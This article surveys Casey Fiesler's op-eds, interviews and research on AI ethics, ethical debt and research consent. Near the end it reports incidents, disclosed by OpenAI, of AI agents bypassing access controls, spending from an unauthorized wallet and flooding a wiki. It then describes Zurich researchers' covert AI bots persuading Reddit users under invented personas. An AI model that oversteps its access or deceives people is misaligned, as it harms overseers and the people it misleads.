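# Casey Fiesler's op-eds, press commentary and interviews on AI ethics

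## Casey Fiesler's work and public record

Casey Fiesler is an associate professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder. She studies technology ethics, internet law and online communities, and comments on all three in opinion pieces, in the press and on social media. Much of her recent commentary is about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Much of her older commentary is about platform governance, which covers the rules, enforcement and community norms that determine what happens on an online service. The two subjects now overlap because services such as YouTube and Pinterest have to write rules for AI-generated posts.

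Fiesler (2024) lists four degrees in a CV updated that January: a bachelor's in applied psychology (2003) and a master's in human-computer interaction (2005) from Georgia Tech, a law degree from Vanderbilt (2009), and a PhD in human-centered computing from Georgia Tech (2015). Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Fiesler joined the University of Colorado Boulder in 2015 as a founding faculty member in its information science department. Fiesler's home page also lists an endowed professorship and a courtesy post in computer science.

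Two roles on Fiesler's CV largely explain why reporters call her. Since 2009 she has served on the legal committee of the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that supports fan fiction and other fan creations, which gave her a working knowledge of copyright and website rules. In 2016 she joined the research ethics committee of SIGCHI, the main professional body for human-computer interaction, and she chaired it from 2021 to 2023. That made her an obvious source for stories about scientists who studied people online without asking them. She had also researched that question as one of six investigators on a project about the ethics of studying people through their data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US scientific research, gave the project almost $3 million between 2017 and 2021.

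### Op-eds, interviews, quotes and posts

Fiesler's public statements range from full essays to single sentences in other people's articles. Her signed op-eds are the best evidence of what she thinks. In her CV, she lists a selection of them and links each to a grant or a paper. The table adds one from 2026.

| Date | Outlet | Subject | Research behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Slate | Companies that do not want users to read their terms of service | An NSF grant |
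| December 2018 | How We Get To Next | What tech scandals reveal about computer science teaching | A grant for ethics in computing courses |
| March 2019 | How We Get To Next | Scientists who study people's tweets | The NSF data ethics project |
| April 2019 | Slate | A fan fiction archive's nomination for a Hugo, a science fiction award | An NSF grant on widening access to computing |
| September 2020 | WIRED (with Natalie Garrett) | Ethical debt in technology | An NSF early-career award |
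| November 2022 | The Conversation | Why leaving Twitter would be hard | A study of fan communities that changed sites |
| April 2023 | The Conversation | Ethical debt in AI | The same early-career award |
| February 2026 | The Conversation | TikTok's new terms | Fiesler's studies of how readable website terms are |

An op-ed has room for a complete argument, including points that seem to conflict, as Fiesler's 2026 piece on TikTok shows. The Conversation (2026), a nonprofit outlet where academics write and journalists edit, ran it on 6 February, two weeks after TikTok's American users had to accept new terms under new owners. Fiesler (2026), in *Fears about TikTok’s policy changes point to a deeper problem*, compared the new documents with older versions and with other companies' policies, and found that the most widely shared "alarming" passages had barely changed or were standard in the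 industry. She also wrote that distrust of technology companies "isn't exactly irrational". A reporter who quoted only one of these points could have given readers opposite impressions of her view, depending on which one they chose. But an op-ed responds to one news event, an editor has shaped it, and its author may since have changed her mind.

In a long interview, the host can press a point and the speaker can qualify it. *Ethics, AI, and Human-centered Computing with Dr. Casey Fiesler* (Hanselman, 2024), the 23 May 2024 episode of the technology podcast Hanselminutes, is devoted to a conversation about AI and ethics. An earlier example is the Denver Museum of Nature & Science's *The AI Revolution and Misinformation*, a June 2023 conversation with Kristan Uhlenbrock, who directs the museum's institute. The host chooses the topic in such interviews (at the museum it was misinformation),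 so the time spent on a topic is a poor guide to how much it matters to Fiesler. Improvised phrases also deserve less weight than edited ones.

Most of the record consists of short quotes chosen by reporters. In University of Colorado Boulder's *#Chatterbots* (2024), Fiesler said that several people on social media had told her about conversations at work over "how to do A.I.", because everyone felt they had to adopt it quickly, "even if it doesn't make sense". This is fair evidence of what Fiesler thinks about the rush to adopt AI, but weak evidence about companies, since it rests on what an unstated number of people chose to tell her online.

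Fiesler also publishes short videos and posts. She posted her first TikTok in November 2020, after a YouTube commenter suggested it, and did not expect much. Within months, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *TikTok Ethics* (2022), several videos had passed hundreds of thousands of views, and one about a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok's algorithm had reached 1.3 million. On Bluesky, she describes herself as "kind of a content creator" who is "not influencing anyone to do anything except maybe learn things". The description fits her videos about AI, many of which explain a concept or a news item. They are a good guide to what she thinks the public should understand, but a weaker guide to what she would defend against a determined critic, because a one-minute explanation leaves out the objections.

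### From terms of service to chatbots

Fiesler's *Press & Public Scholarship* lists well over a hundred dated press items from April 2014 to November 2025, separating coverage of her research from stories that mention or quote her. She chose the entries herself, so the list is not a neutral sample, but it is long enough to show how reporters' questions changed.

Fiesler's list of press coverage includes April 2014 stories in Engadget and the New York Times about how confusing terms of service are. In March 2018 the Denver Post and other Colorado outlets covered a study that found most Twitter users did not know that researchers collect and analyze their tweets. Two more entries date from the same week, when the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. After the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content in December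 2018, the list gained seven stories in eight days, from outlets including CNN, the Washington Post and The Verge. Reporters wanted to know whether users would leave and where they would go, which Fiesler was already studying in fan communities. They asked much the same question in November 2022, after Elon Musk took over Twitter.

Fiesler's press page lists stories about AI from well before ChatGPT. Vice wrote in July 2020 about the record industry's pursuit of parody songs written by an algorithm, the Washington Post in May 2021 about a biased image-cropping tool at Twitter, and the Daily Beast in September 2022 about bias in image generators such as DALL-E. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the questions turned abruptly to schools and universities. By 2025 they had spread to AI in everyday online life. That year, Science and The Atlantic covered an AI experiment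 on Reddit users, MIT Technology Review covered people who grieved when OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model, and CNN covered AI-generated images on Pinterest. (The press page dates the MIT Technology Review story to April, but Fiesler's home page dates it to August, when OpenAI withdrew the model.) NPR also interviewed Fiesler that August about YouTube and "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated content posted in large quantities.

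The technology changed a good deal over those eleven years, but the complaint changed less. In many of the stories, people discover that a service they use, or someone with access to it, has done something they did not expect and do not remember agreeing to. The 2026 op-ed on TikTok returned to terms of service, the first subject on the press list.

### ChatGPT in education and AI literacy

Five entries on the press page concern ChatGPT in the months after its release, most of them about education. Fortune asked on 15 December 2022 whether the college essay would survive. The Denver Post reported in February 2023 that Colorado schools were bracing for ChatGPT, and ten days later the university's own news service answered "5 burning questions" about it. In March the student newspaper, the CU Independent, reported that Boulder faculty had concerns about ChatGPT on campus, and in April Science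 News covered how systems like it would disrupt education. Fiesler also sat on a university panel about ChatGPT on 2 February 2023. The headlines show what reporters were asking, but they are not evidence of Fiesler's position on whether schools should ban ChatGPT or whether teachers can detect it in student work.

Fiesler's position on what people should learn about AI is much clearer. NCWIT's *AI Ethics for Everyone with Casey Fiesler* (2026) is a talk for the National Center for Women & Information Technology, a US nonprofit that works to bring more women into computing. Its summary defines AI literacy as understanding how the systems work and what they do to people, "not how to use AI." Her argument starts from what she calls a bad habit, in computing courses and in industry, of treating ethics as a specialty or as someone else's job. Separating ethics from computing in this way follows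 older, often gendered ideas about what counts as real computing and therefore who belongs in the field. Far more kinds of people can learn enough to criticize AI than currently help build it, so including criticism in the definition of literacy opens the field to more of them.

Some computer scientists have resisted this for decades. In *AI Ethics for All*, the slides for a 2022 keynote, Fiesler cited a 1996 proposal to add ethics and social impact to the computer science curriculum, and an objection that the material had "no algorithms, no data structures, no mathematical analysis" and was not computer science. The objection describes the material accurately, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to prepare people whose programs will affect others. A better criticism of the 2026 definition is that it draws the line too sharply, because a student who has watched a chatbot invent a reference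 has learned something about how it works by using it.

Outside the classroom, Fiesler teaches through her AI ethics syllabus, a web page that sorts her short videos by concept. An early version, *AI Ethics w/ Professor Casey*, included clips on the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can pass as human in conversation), the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, and how ChatGPT works. The research blog beSpacific's *AI Ethics with Professor Casey* reproduces a later introduction, in which Fiesler calls the page "very much under construction", shares it "as of June 2025" and points to a companion spreadsheet of AI ethics news. She announced the official launch on 4 August 2025 and described the page as a resource for teachers and learners.

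Fiesler had shared teaching resources before. In November 2017 the website Boing Boing pointed readers to a list of more than 50 technology ethics courses, and *Syllabus*, the reading list for a later data ethics course from the teaching group fast.ai, credits Fiesler with leading a crowd-sourced spreadsheet of over 250 syllabi. The choice of video also has research behind it. *Visions of a Discipline* (2024), which Fiesler co-wrote, analyzed introductory AI courses on YouTube, on the grounds that students and the general public increasingly learn about AI there as well as in formal classes.

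People who want more structure can take an online course, which the University of Colorado Boulder lists as *CSCA 5274*. It has a little over eight hours of material, and half the grade comes from peer-reviewed work. Master's students can earn credit for it, and Coursera offers the same course to the public at beginner level as *AI Ethics and Society's Future*. Fiesler also speaks to audiences outside computer science. In July 2025 she talked about AI's effects on society to middle and high school students at a summer camp in Colorado's St Vrain Valley. In September she ran sessions on AI ethics for the staff of Arapahoe Libraries, and in November she gave a keynote on information ethics and literacy in the age of generative AI at an American Library Association forum in Denver.

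### The canceled AI literacy grant

Part of this work lost its funding on Friday 18 April 2025, when the NSF began terminating hundreds of active grants. Late that evening, Fiesler learned that her grant for building AI literacy was among them. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times article *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* that it was one of her three NSF grants. She told them it was the one she "thought was totally safe."

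The grant paid college students to make educational videos and other posts about AI, so that researchers could test whether they improved people's AI literacy and ability to spot misinformation. KUNC, the public radio station for northern Colorado, reported that the grant was worth about $268,000. According to The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news outlet, Fiesler was almost midway through the two-year grant.

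The NSF gave Fiesler no official reason for the cut. Her "best guess" was that the word "misinformation" in the project's public summary was responsible. She told The Hechinger Report that the work had no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) aspect, the other main target of the cuts. Her guess is a good one, because on the day of the cuts the agency announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, which it said could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Several other researchers told O'Brien, a technology writer at the Associated Press, that they could think of no explanation except words such as "censorship" or "misinformation" in their summaries. One of them, Eric Wustrow, a Boulder engineer who had shared an earlier NSF grant with Fiesler, wondered whether officials had simply searched for certain words and ignored the context. The NSF said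 that "there is not a list of words" to avoid, but this does little to weaken Fiesler's guess, because an official who read her summary carefully would have found the same stated aim.

In the story, O'Brien described Fiesler's project without quoting her and noted that AI literacy was also a priority of President Trump's education department. On 23 April, five days after the first terminations, Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education for young Americans. Fiesler told KUNC that the White House's stated support for AI education made the decision especially surprising. She gave these interviews as someone who had lost money, not as an outside expert, so she had first-hand knowledge of what happened to the project but no special knowledge of the government's motives.

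The NSF told researchers they could not appeal, although it normally lets scientists dispute funding decisions. A court order then in force barred it from ending active awards to comply with Trump's executive orders. The NSF said its cancellations did not violate the order, but declined to explain why when Miller and Zimmer asked. They counted more than 400 terminated awards in the first few days. The American Educational Research Association reported in its notice *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) that the total had passed 1,700 by 21 May, including 800 from the NSF's directorate for science and mathematics education.

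## Ethical debt and who pays for rushed AI

Fiesler's main argument about rushed AI adapts the programming term "technical debt", the future work of fixing software that a team built quickly rather than carefully. Ethical debt is the social harm that builds up when developers do not consider what a product might do to people, and it usually falls on others. Fiesler and Natalie Garrett, a PhD student in her lab, made this argument in WIRED in September 2020. Fiesler applied it to generative AI in an April 2023 op-ed for The Conversation, which the World Economic Forum also ran as *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?*

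### How the analogy works and where it breaks

The idea came out of Garrett's work with startups. In ATIH's *Changemakers*, an interview for the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, Garrett explained that product teams use "technical debt" for shortcuts they expect to fix later. They take these shortcuts because they lack time or expertise, because they have not considered all the ways people might use the product, or because the business has decided to accept the risk. Garrett argued that ethical debt has much the same causes. In *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*, slides that cite the WIRED op-ed, Fiesler (2022) added that ethical debt rests on the assumption that a company can deal with the harms once it finds out what they are.

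That assumption is often reasonable for code, but it fails for people because by then "the harm is already done", as Fiesler said in *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, a 2021 University of Colorado Boulder interview. A company with bad code pays its own engineers to repair it, whereas those who incur ethical debt, Fiesler wrote in 2023, "are rarely the people who pay for it".

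Fiesler's early example of ethical debt was Zoombombing, in which strangers broke into video calls to disrupt them or abuse the people on them. The Tang Institute, a teaching center at a Massachusetts boarding school, describes a video essay in which she used it to introduce the concept and argued that developers should anticipate such misuse. Her 2022 slides quote Zoom's chief executive as saying, "The risks, the misuse, we never thought about that."

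Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and in some ways that word is better than "debt", because a lender agrees to lend, while nobody on those calls had agreed to anything, and some harms cannot be repaid. But engineers already use "debt". Fiesler was also right to write "rarely" rather than "never", since companies can suffer too. Her op-ed mentions that Google's share price fell after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in a company demonstration, and in 2021 she named the threat of bad publicity as a reason for even an unscrupulous company to think ahead. Between the two op-eds, Petrozzino (2021) took up the same question in an academic journal article, *Who pays for ethical debt in AI?*

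### A medical algorithm that used cost to measure need

One example in the 2023 op-ed is a medical risk algorithm in which outside researchers found racial bias. Fiesler wrote that it "was being applied to around 200 million Americans". That number is too high for a single product. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it counts everyone subject to tools of this type. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, who tested the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), put the number of patients it affected in the millions.

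Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. It gave each patient a risk score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that a score in the 97th percentile or above put a patient forward automatically, and a score from the 55th to the 96th left the decision partly to the patient's doctor. The score predicted the patient's future health care costs. Sick people generally cost more, and hospitals already have the cost data.

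The predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients get less treatment than equally sick white patients, so the US health system spends less on them, and the algorithm treated low spending as good health. In records from almost 50,000 patients, Black patients at the 97th percentile had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

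The developers had saved themselves trouble by using a convenient measure, and patients missed out on extra care as a result. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and helped them look for a better measure. A version that combined predicted costs with predicted illness cut one measure of bias by 86%. So the software was fairly easy to repair, as with ordinary technical debt, but the repair didn't help patients who had already missed out on care.

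The researchers called the use of cost a reasonable choice, and comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Developers would have had a much better chance of finding it if they had asked which patients cost little for reasons other than good health. Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits "before their product touches a real patient". The case supports Fiesler's view that companies can find such harms early, although finding this one required data analysis and knowledge of health care more than imagination. The evidence is limited, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, to one algorithm at one academic medical center.

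### "Unintended consequences"

In 2023 Fiesler predicted that companies would describe the harm from their rushed chatbots as unintended or unanticipated. She accepted that nobody can see the future and that AI "is designed to produce the unforeseen", but a company can often predict harm it doesn't intend. She argued that there were already so many examples of AI reproducing bias that it was "disingenuous" to suggest technologists could not speculate accurately about many of the consequences. Microsoft had a precedent in its Twitter chatbot Tay, which it shut down almost immediately in 2016 after the bot posted misogynist and white supremacist messages. In 2023 its new AI-powered Bing unsettled some early users.

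Fiesler describes two failures that need different remedies. In the 2021 interview she said that many ethical problems in technology were unintentional, because people "don't necessarily see the potential harms". The 2023 op-ed opens with an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things "that can be fixed later". That executive expected problems and wanted to go ahead anyway. Teaching developers to foresee harm helps with the first failure but does little about the second. Fiesler wrote that thinking ahead was "the only way to decrease ethical debt", which is too strong, since rules that made companies pay for the harm would also give them a reason to prevent it.

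In 2024, Fiesler told the University of Colorado Boulder that chatbots can help a stuck writer or supply characters for a tabletop game, but that the idea of generative AI "doing everything, everywhere" was absurd. She wanted chatbots kept out of legal, medical and business advice, and out of social media conversations that should be between people. By then a New York City chatbot had encouraged small-business owners to break the law, Google's AI had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, and a Meta chatbot had posed as a parent to reassure someone about local schools. Fiesler gave Meta some credit for labeling the account as AI, but she still thought the company should have anticipated the problem, because a language model predicts the next word and will inevitably get some answers wrong.

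It amazed Fiesler that such rich companies were surprised, given that undergraduates in her ethics class "come up with all the things that could go wrong". Her amazement is partly hindsight. A class that lists twenty possible failures will probably include the one that happens, but a company has to decide which of the twenty to spend money on. And if undergraduates really can foresee these problems, the pressure Fiesler described, with everyone feeling they must adopt AI quickly, is a more likely cause of companies' failures than a lack of foresight. A company that waits may lose business to one that doesn't, while most of the harm from rushing falls on other people.

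### The Black Mirror Writers Room

Fiesler's remedy is ethical speculation, the practice of imagining how a technology could cause harm, so that designers can change it before it does. The method draws on her legal training and her science fiction writing. Law students learn "issue spotting", which means picking out the legal problems in a complicated set of facts. In her law journal essay *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*, she argued that people who design and regulate technology can learn foresight in a similar way.

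Some scientists object that they have no training for this. After the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, some told researchers that they did not feel "qualified" to do so. Fiesler had answered a similar complaint in her 2018 essay on teaching, *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*, published in How We Get To Next. She called it "a fair point" and said it was the reason to teach speculation.

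The essay introduced the Black Mirror Writers Room, a classroom exercise named after a television series about technology going wrong. Small groups of students each take an issue such as algorithmic bias or online harassment. They imagine a current technology one step further along, work out who might suffer, and pitch the result as an episode. One idea started with software that could tell from people's social media posts that they were sick and send them medication. The darker version ran purely for profit and calculated whether a depressed person was more likely to buy antidepressants or heroin. Students then discuss how to prevent the future they imagined. Fiesler pushes them to say what the people building the technology could do, because "We should have laws for that" is too easy an answer. She also asks for "Light Mirror" plots, in which technology makes life better.

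In *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) studied how the exercise worked in universities. Shamika Klassen, then a PhD student, interviewed 12 instructors: eight in the United States, two in Canada and two in Britain. Ten had used Fiesler's exercise or a variation on it, and the other two had invented similar ones. The instructors said that students found the exercises fun, worked well together and used what they had learned in the rest of the course. One group imagined an autistic job applicant who does not make eye contact and is shut out of every job by an AI interview system. A machine learning instructor liked being able to raise ethics without lecturing on it.

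The instructors also reported problems. Some wanted more guidance on ethics for themselves, and students who had never seen the show needed extra explanation. One pointed out that a police state with facial recognition is not fiction for students who have lived in one. Morgan Ames, who taught at UC Berkeley and had worked as a designer, warned that people asked to imagine a user lean heavily on their own experience. In design work, Ames said, they almost always imagined "a middle-class white person". There was a hint of this in the study, where none of the specific student examples that instructors described involved race.

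This is good evidence that teachers who choose the exercise tend to like it, but weak evidence about what students learn. Klassen and Fiesler interviewed no students, had no comparison group, and found most of the instructors through public mentions of the exercise, which probably favored enthusiasts. They wrote that it "may be a stretch" to expect one session to have a deep or permanent effect. The study included no working design teams, so it could not show whether speculation changes products. Unlike a student, a designer who imagines a harm then has to persuade a manager to delay a release.

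In 2023, Fiesler described design teams as the next step, and her five-year federal grant of almost $550,000 included plans for a toolkit for designers. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) instead took up Ames's concern in *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror*, running the exercise in workshops with Black women and femmes, whose pitches featured survival, resistance and reimagined technology. The workshops widen the range of people doing the imagining, but they don't show what a company would do with the participants' ideas.

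### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter warned that AI might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Several AI ethics researchers objected. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper the letter cited, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell and her co-authors called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

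In her op-ed, Fiesler agreed with these critics that the letter's focus on "hypothetical risks" ignored harms that were already happening. She added, without citing a survey, that there was "little disagreement among AI ethicists that AI development needs to slow down". She therefore shared the letter's wish for a slower pace, but she did not endorse the six-month pause. Her description of the letter was slightly unfair because, as *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* notes, the letter also raised job losses and misinformation, two of the concerns in her own op-ed.

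Fiesler urges technologists to speculate about harm but faults a letter for doing so. She wants them to consider consequences "in the very near future", rather than design with "far-off robot wars in mind". Her students may imagine a technology 50 years away, but only as practice for one they might build next week. In 2018 she saw no need yet to legislate for a robot's right to own property. Her position is therefore consistent about method, but it does not explain why a distant risk should get less attention if it is serious enough.

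The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a better way to draw the line in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He defends speculation within a "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about AI and society now. Within it, an ethicist can ask what hazards would follow if AI gained a certain ability, without claiming to predict how everything will turn out. Lazar's example of success is discriminatory AI, which has so far done less harm than the research literature might have led people to fear. He credits researchers who exposed the biases before or soon after companies deployed the systems. It is hard to know what would have happened without them, and the warning came late for patients scored by the medical algorithm.

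Fiesler's near-future speculation fits easily within this horizon, but she endorsed the criticism of the letter, and Lazar rejects it. Lazar writes that the complaint that future risks distract from current harms is "wrong on every level", because whether concern about one problem helps or hurts another is a question for evidence, and the future risks might be worse. Lazar also suspects that AI capable of transforming nearly every part of society is close enough to study in this way. If so, the letter's subject is suited to the skill Fiesler teaches. This does not answer the other argument in the critics' statement, that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". That argument concerns who is responsible, and it applies to future harms as well.

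### Company disclosures and calls to slow down in 2026

Fiesler also wrote in 2023 that technology companies rarely identified bias and inequality in their AI publicly, and that outside researchers did much of the work of finding them. Since then, OpenAI has begun to report a different kind of problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Most of the incidents date from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

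All 19 are cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' instructions or wishes, so they do not contradict what Fiesler wrote about bias. They do show a company regularly publishing its own failures, which is more openness than her op-ed would lead a reader to expect, but outsiders did much to bring this about. In early September researchers published their discovery of roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases to itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the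 watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

The incidents also weaken the criticism that the pause letter's concerns were hypothetical. An AI agent breaking into outside systems is far less serious than the "loss of control of our civilization" feared in the letter, but it is a real loss of control, and it happened only three years later.

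Opinion inside the companies has changed too. In 2023 Fiesler contrasted growing public concern with sentiment in technology companies, which she described as "quite the opposite" of slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September. Her contrast is therefore out of date, at least for what people in the industry say publicly. These statements don't test her claim about agreement among AI ethicists, because they came from company employees and an executive. The employees' letter was about AI development carried out by AI itself, which is closer to the subject of the 2023 pause letter than to the bias, privacy and labor problems in Fiesler's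 op-ed.

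## Consent, public posts and AI research

Fiesler sums up her view of research ethics as "data is people". She means that being able to see a post does not settle whether someone may collect it, study it or use it to train AI. Public data, meaning posts, images and other material that anyone can view online, mostly falls outside the rules that protect research participants. Under US regulations, a study normally involves human subjects only if the investigator intervenes in people's lives, interacts with them or obtains identifiable private information. Many university ethics boards therefore do not review studies of public posts or expect researchers to obtain informed consent, which is a person's agreement to take part after learning what the research involves.

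Fiesler set out her objection in a 2019 op-ed for How We Get To Next, *Scientists Like Me Are Studying Your Tweets*. Harvard researchers had released data from college students' Facebook profiles in 2008, and Danish researchers had released profiles from the dating site OkCupid in 2016. Both groups said in their defense that the data was already public. Fiesler agreed that this mattered, but argued that researchers should also consider a post's content, who wrote it and how they plan to use it. A tweet about a sexually transmitted disease is more sensitive than one about breakfast, and quoting either in a paper may expose it to readers the person who wrote it never expected.

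Her examples included researchers who collected YouTube videos in which people documented their gender transitions, and used them to train facial recognition software. The people in the videos had shared them to help others in their community, and their photos ended up in scientific papers without their knowledge. Another team trained an algorithm on dating profiles to guess sexual orientation from a photograph, which can reveal something a person never made public.

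Fiesler did not want to stop such research. She wrote that the risks were low for most people and that most researchers were thoughtful. She also admitted that her advice to judge each case on its own frustrated colleagues who wanted clear rules. They had a point, since an ethics board would struggle to enforce that advice and a careless researcher could easily claim to have followed it.

### What users and website terms say

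The op-ed drew on a survey that Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes ran in July 2016 and published in 2018. They paid Twitter users $1.50 each to answer questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They analyzed the 268 valid responses from people whose main account was public. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and about 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But only 29% would have opted out of all such research, and 53% would have agreed if a university researcher had asked. Fiesler told CU Boulder (2018) that people were "more upset about not being told" than about the research itself.

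Their answers also depended heavily on the details. The table gives the share who said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable with each use of one of their tweets.

| Use of the tweet | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Researchers analyze it along with millions of others | 21% |
| Researchers analyze it along with a few dozen others | 47% |
| Researchers tell the author only afterward | 50% |
| Researchers also analyze the author's public profile | 55% |
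| A paper quotes it with the author's username | 56% |
| Researchers use it after the author has deleted it | 64% |
| Researchers never tell the author | 67% |

Fiesler and Proferes recommended asking permission where reasonable, and otherwise telling people afterward and offering to remove their posts. Their survey is a decent guide to what surprises people, but the sample was small and about 93% American. Before asking respondents how they felt, Fiesler and Proferes also told them that the people whose tweets researchers use "are never told" in most cases, which may have made them warier. The survey was about academic studies and came years before most people had heard of generative AI, so it cannot show how users feel about companies training chatbots on their posts.

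Some researchers look to a website's terms of service for a clearer rule. In 2020 Fiesler and two colleagues published a study of the terms of more than 100 social media sites. Bans on data scraping (the automated collection of material from websites) were common, but they were ambiguous and inconsistent and took little account of context. The team concluded that researchers should look beyond the terms when deciding what is ethical, because a site's terms may permit a harmful use or forbid a study that would serve the public.

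Researchers' own papers offer only limited guidance. Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Remember the Human*, reviewed 134 papers that used Reddit data and included some discussion of ethics. The review covers problems such as privacy, vulnerable groups and unintended consequences. It includes only researchers who raised the subject of ethics, and they may be a minority. A 2021 study cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

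### One million Bluesky posts

In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky. Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models and data. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, the dataset showed who had written each post and when. Hundreds of people objected that nobody had asked them. Van Strien took it down within hours and wrote that the approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection."

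There is a reasonable case for the dataset. Bluesky is designed to put every event on the network into a public feed, the "firehose", which anyone can read. Van Strien wanted to help people build tools for the network. A paper on misinformation, published earlier that year, had already used 235 million Bluesky posts, so a dataset less than a hundredth of that size arguably did nothing new.

But that paper used anonymized data and explained how people could have their posts excluded. Fiesler and Proferes's survey suggests that such precautions matter more than the size of the dataset, since few respondents minded being one among millions, but most minded if researchers also examined their profiles. Removing the names from van Strien's dataset would probably have addressed much of the complaint, but not the objections of people who opposed any use of their posts in AI. It also would not have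 fully addressed the purpose of the research, one of the tests in Fiesler's op-ed, because someone who publishes a dataset for general use cannot know what others will do with it.

Withdrawing the dataset did little to protect anyone. Other people soon posted datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million Bluesky posts, partly to provoke the users who had complained. In the description of the largest, users who did not want a record of their posts were told, "Then don't post". Fiesler had answered that argument in 2019, when she pointed out that people who rely on an online support group can lose that support if they don't post. Neil Brown, a lawyer specializing in internet law, told 404 Media that European data protection law does not treat personal data as "fair game" just because someone has made it public. But appeals to conscience will not stop people who see nothing wrong with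 collecting posts this way. Stopping them would take a rule that Bluesky or a regulator could enforce, and Bluesky said at the time that it was "exploring methods for consent."

### A forum that had asked researchers to get permission

Some online communities already set conditions for researchers. The rules of r/schizophrenia, a subreddit (a forum within Reddit) for discussing the illness, required researchers to get the moderators' approval. Researchers in Britain collected posts from the forum without ever contacting the moderators, to study what it is like to receive the diagnosis. They anonymized the posts and published their paper in June 2024. After complaints, they retracted it that December, and the lead author apologized for the distress.

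Several readers of Retraction Watch thought the retraction was absurd. One compared the study to research on letters to a newspaper, and said the researchers had studied people's public actions without experimenting on them. Another thought US rules would almost certainly have exempted the study because the posters were anonymous. A third replied that a group that has asked researchers to get approval is different from passersby in a street. That is the better argument in this case, since writing to the moderators would have taken very little effort. Requiring their approval does give moderators a lot of power to speak for people who never chose them, although members of r/schizophrenia voted afterward to keep the rule. The moderators also gave users a tag for opting out of research, but removed it because nobody used it.

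### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known dispute was over a study in which researchers who identified themselves as being from the University of Zurich used AI to join debates on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members. The study ran from November 2024 to March 2025. People on the subreddit post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

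According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, the language models saw only the post. For "personalized" replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, had an AI judge pick the best, and posted it, usually after around 15 minutes.

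Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers told the subreddit they had started with 34 accounts, 21 of which were hidden from other users within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting. By the moderators' count, the bots posted about 1,700 comments. Many included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced comments from bots posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Another bot posed as a trauma counselor.

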